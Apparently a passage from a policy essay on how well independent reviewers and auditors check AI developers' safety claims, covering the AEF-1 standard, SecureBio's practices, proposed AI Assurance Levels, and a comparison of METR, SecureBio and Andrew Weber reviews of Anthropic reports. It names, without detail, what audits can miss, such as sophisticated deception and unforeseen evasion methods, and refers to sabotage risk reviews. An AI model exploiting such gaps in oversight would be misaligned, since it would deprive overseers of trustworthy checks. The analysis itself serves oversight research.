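Governments have so far concentrated on how to run tests. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for third-party evaluators that does not cover the interpretation of results. This is understandable, since countries may find it easier to agree on how to run a test than on what the result means. But an evaluator could follow the guidance without anyone checking whether 15% and 14.3% support the conclusion of "no difference".

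The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI models, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, bars pay that depends on the result, and lets evaluators choose their own measures and criteria for success. It also covers disclosure of who the evaluators were, the scope of their work, and any limits on their access or on publication. AEF-1 therefore addresses scope well, and partly addresses the search for new evidence and published disagreements.

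SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published its own stricter practices, which it applies to all its model assessments. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters, tells readers which versions it received, and says so if the access was inadequate. It also discloses whether the developer paid. Developers can see its reports in advance and point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio publishes its own report beside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, and issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind.

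SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely to itself and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the shared questions. A much better score on the shared questions would suggest that the model had learned them in advance. This is a good check on the test, but it does not measure how often SecureBio's staff would find a mistake in somebody else's analysis.

AEF-1 and SecureBio's practices are both for organisations that run their own tests, and so have the data to recompute their own results at any time. An independent test might also show that a developer's conclusion is wrong, even if nobody finds out why. But repeating a trial with 160 participants is expensive, and a new test of the model would not have found the 24 missing people. To find them, someone has to read the developer's records, which neither set of rules specifically requires.

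*Frontier AI Auditing* comes closer, because it is about checking developers' claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Test the model, read selected internal documents and interview key staff | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; differences between documents and practice |
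| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Reproduce a sample of the company's evaluations and interview staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Examine any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspect without warning, using several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

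An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the "no difference" result, because audits at this level rely heavily on what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor could catch the mistake if the trial was in the sample and "reproducing" it meant going back to the list of recruits. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 was not yet feasible.

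The proposal covers most of the seven tests at its higher levels. Auditors would have to state the scope, anything they excluded and why, any reservations, and the reasons for each conclusion. A company could publish only a summary, but the auditor would have to attest that it was fair, a protection Wirecard's investors did not have. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion. The proposal is weaker on showing what changed, because companies may fix problems before the results come out, and a summary of the final report might not mention them.

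Neither SecureBio's practices nor the parts of AEF-1 that SecureBio and Brundage et al. describe include a measured detection rate. The lists of what each assurance level can detect describe what an audit should achieve, and the recommendations do not call for testing them with known errors. Many who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems or might audit them, so they have an interest in higher demand for audits, but they also have good reason to want proof that audits work.

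Brundage and colleagues ask for measures of audit quality, including inter-rater reliability, or how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. But a high rate of agreement can be a sign of lenient reviewing. If two lenient reviewers judged the same 1,000 assessments independently, they would agree on 89% of them because both approve nearly everything, while two strict reviewers would agree on only 77%. Correcting for chance agreement would put the lenient pair near zero and the strict pair at about 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. No correction helps, however, if both reviewers receive the same 136-row spreadsheet and make the same mistake.

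Their proposal to have a second auditor repeat some audits with equivalent access is more promising. An oversight body could compare the two lists of errors and roughly estimate how many both missed. Adding seeded errors to a few of these repeat audits would give a detection rate with little extra work.

### Three reviews compared

The table applies the seven questions to METR's sabotage review, SecureBio's unfinished review of the chemical and biological chapter in Anthropic's August report, and Andrew Weber's prerelease reading of Anthropic's threat report. "Unknown" means that the answer is not in any public document considered here, not that the reviewer failed.

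METR's review does best on these tests, but it was not about biology. It also took only about three weeks, and METR worked mostly from Anthropic's text and answers. That is much closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues cite a similar earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as an example of AAL-1. METR might have missed the mistake in the invented trial if it had not happened to ask how many people were in each group. Six METR employees now have wider access at Anthropic, which could make such checks routine.

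SecureBio's published practices give developers no power to suppress unfavourable findings, but its current terms with Anthropic let the company stop publication. The two may be compatible if reviewing a chapter of a risk report does not count as a model assessment, but then the practices do not protect the review for which readers most need them. SecureBio could resolve this by stating which of its practices apply.

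| Question | METR, sabotage report | SecureBio, August chapter | Andrew Weber, threat report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the reviewer recompute the result from the data? | Unknown; METR mentions documents, answers to questions and its own tests, but no recalculation | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did the reviewer state the scope, including what they did not see? | Yes | Unknown until the review appears | Not in the published quotation |
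| Could the reviewer look for evidence nobody had offered? | Partly, by asking questions | Only in narrow investigations | Unknown |
| Has this reviewer ever withheld approval? | Yes, from the argument about automated research | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did the assessment change because of the review? | Yes, with both versions of the review public | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can the public read the disagreements? | Yes, though Anthropic could have vetoed publication | Only if Anthropic approves | Unknown whether there were any |
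| Does anyone know the reviewer's detection rate? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
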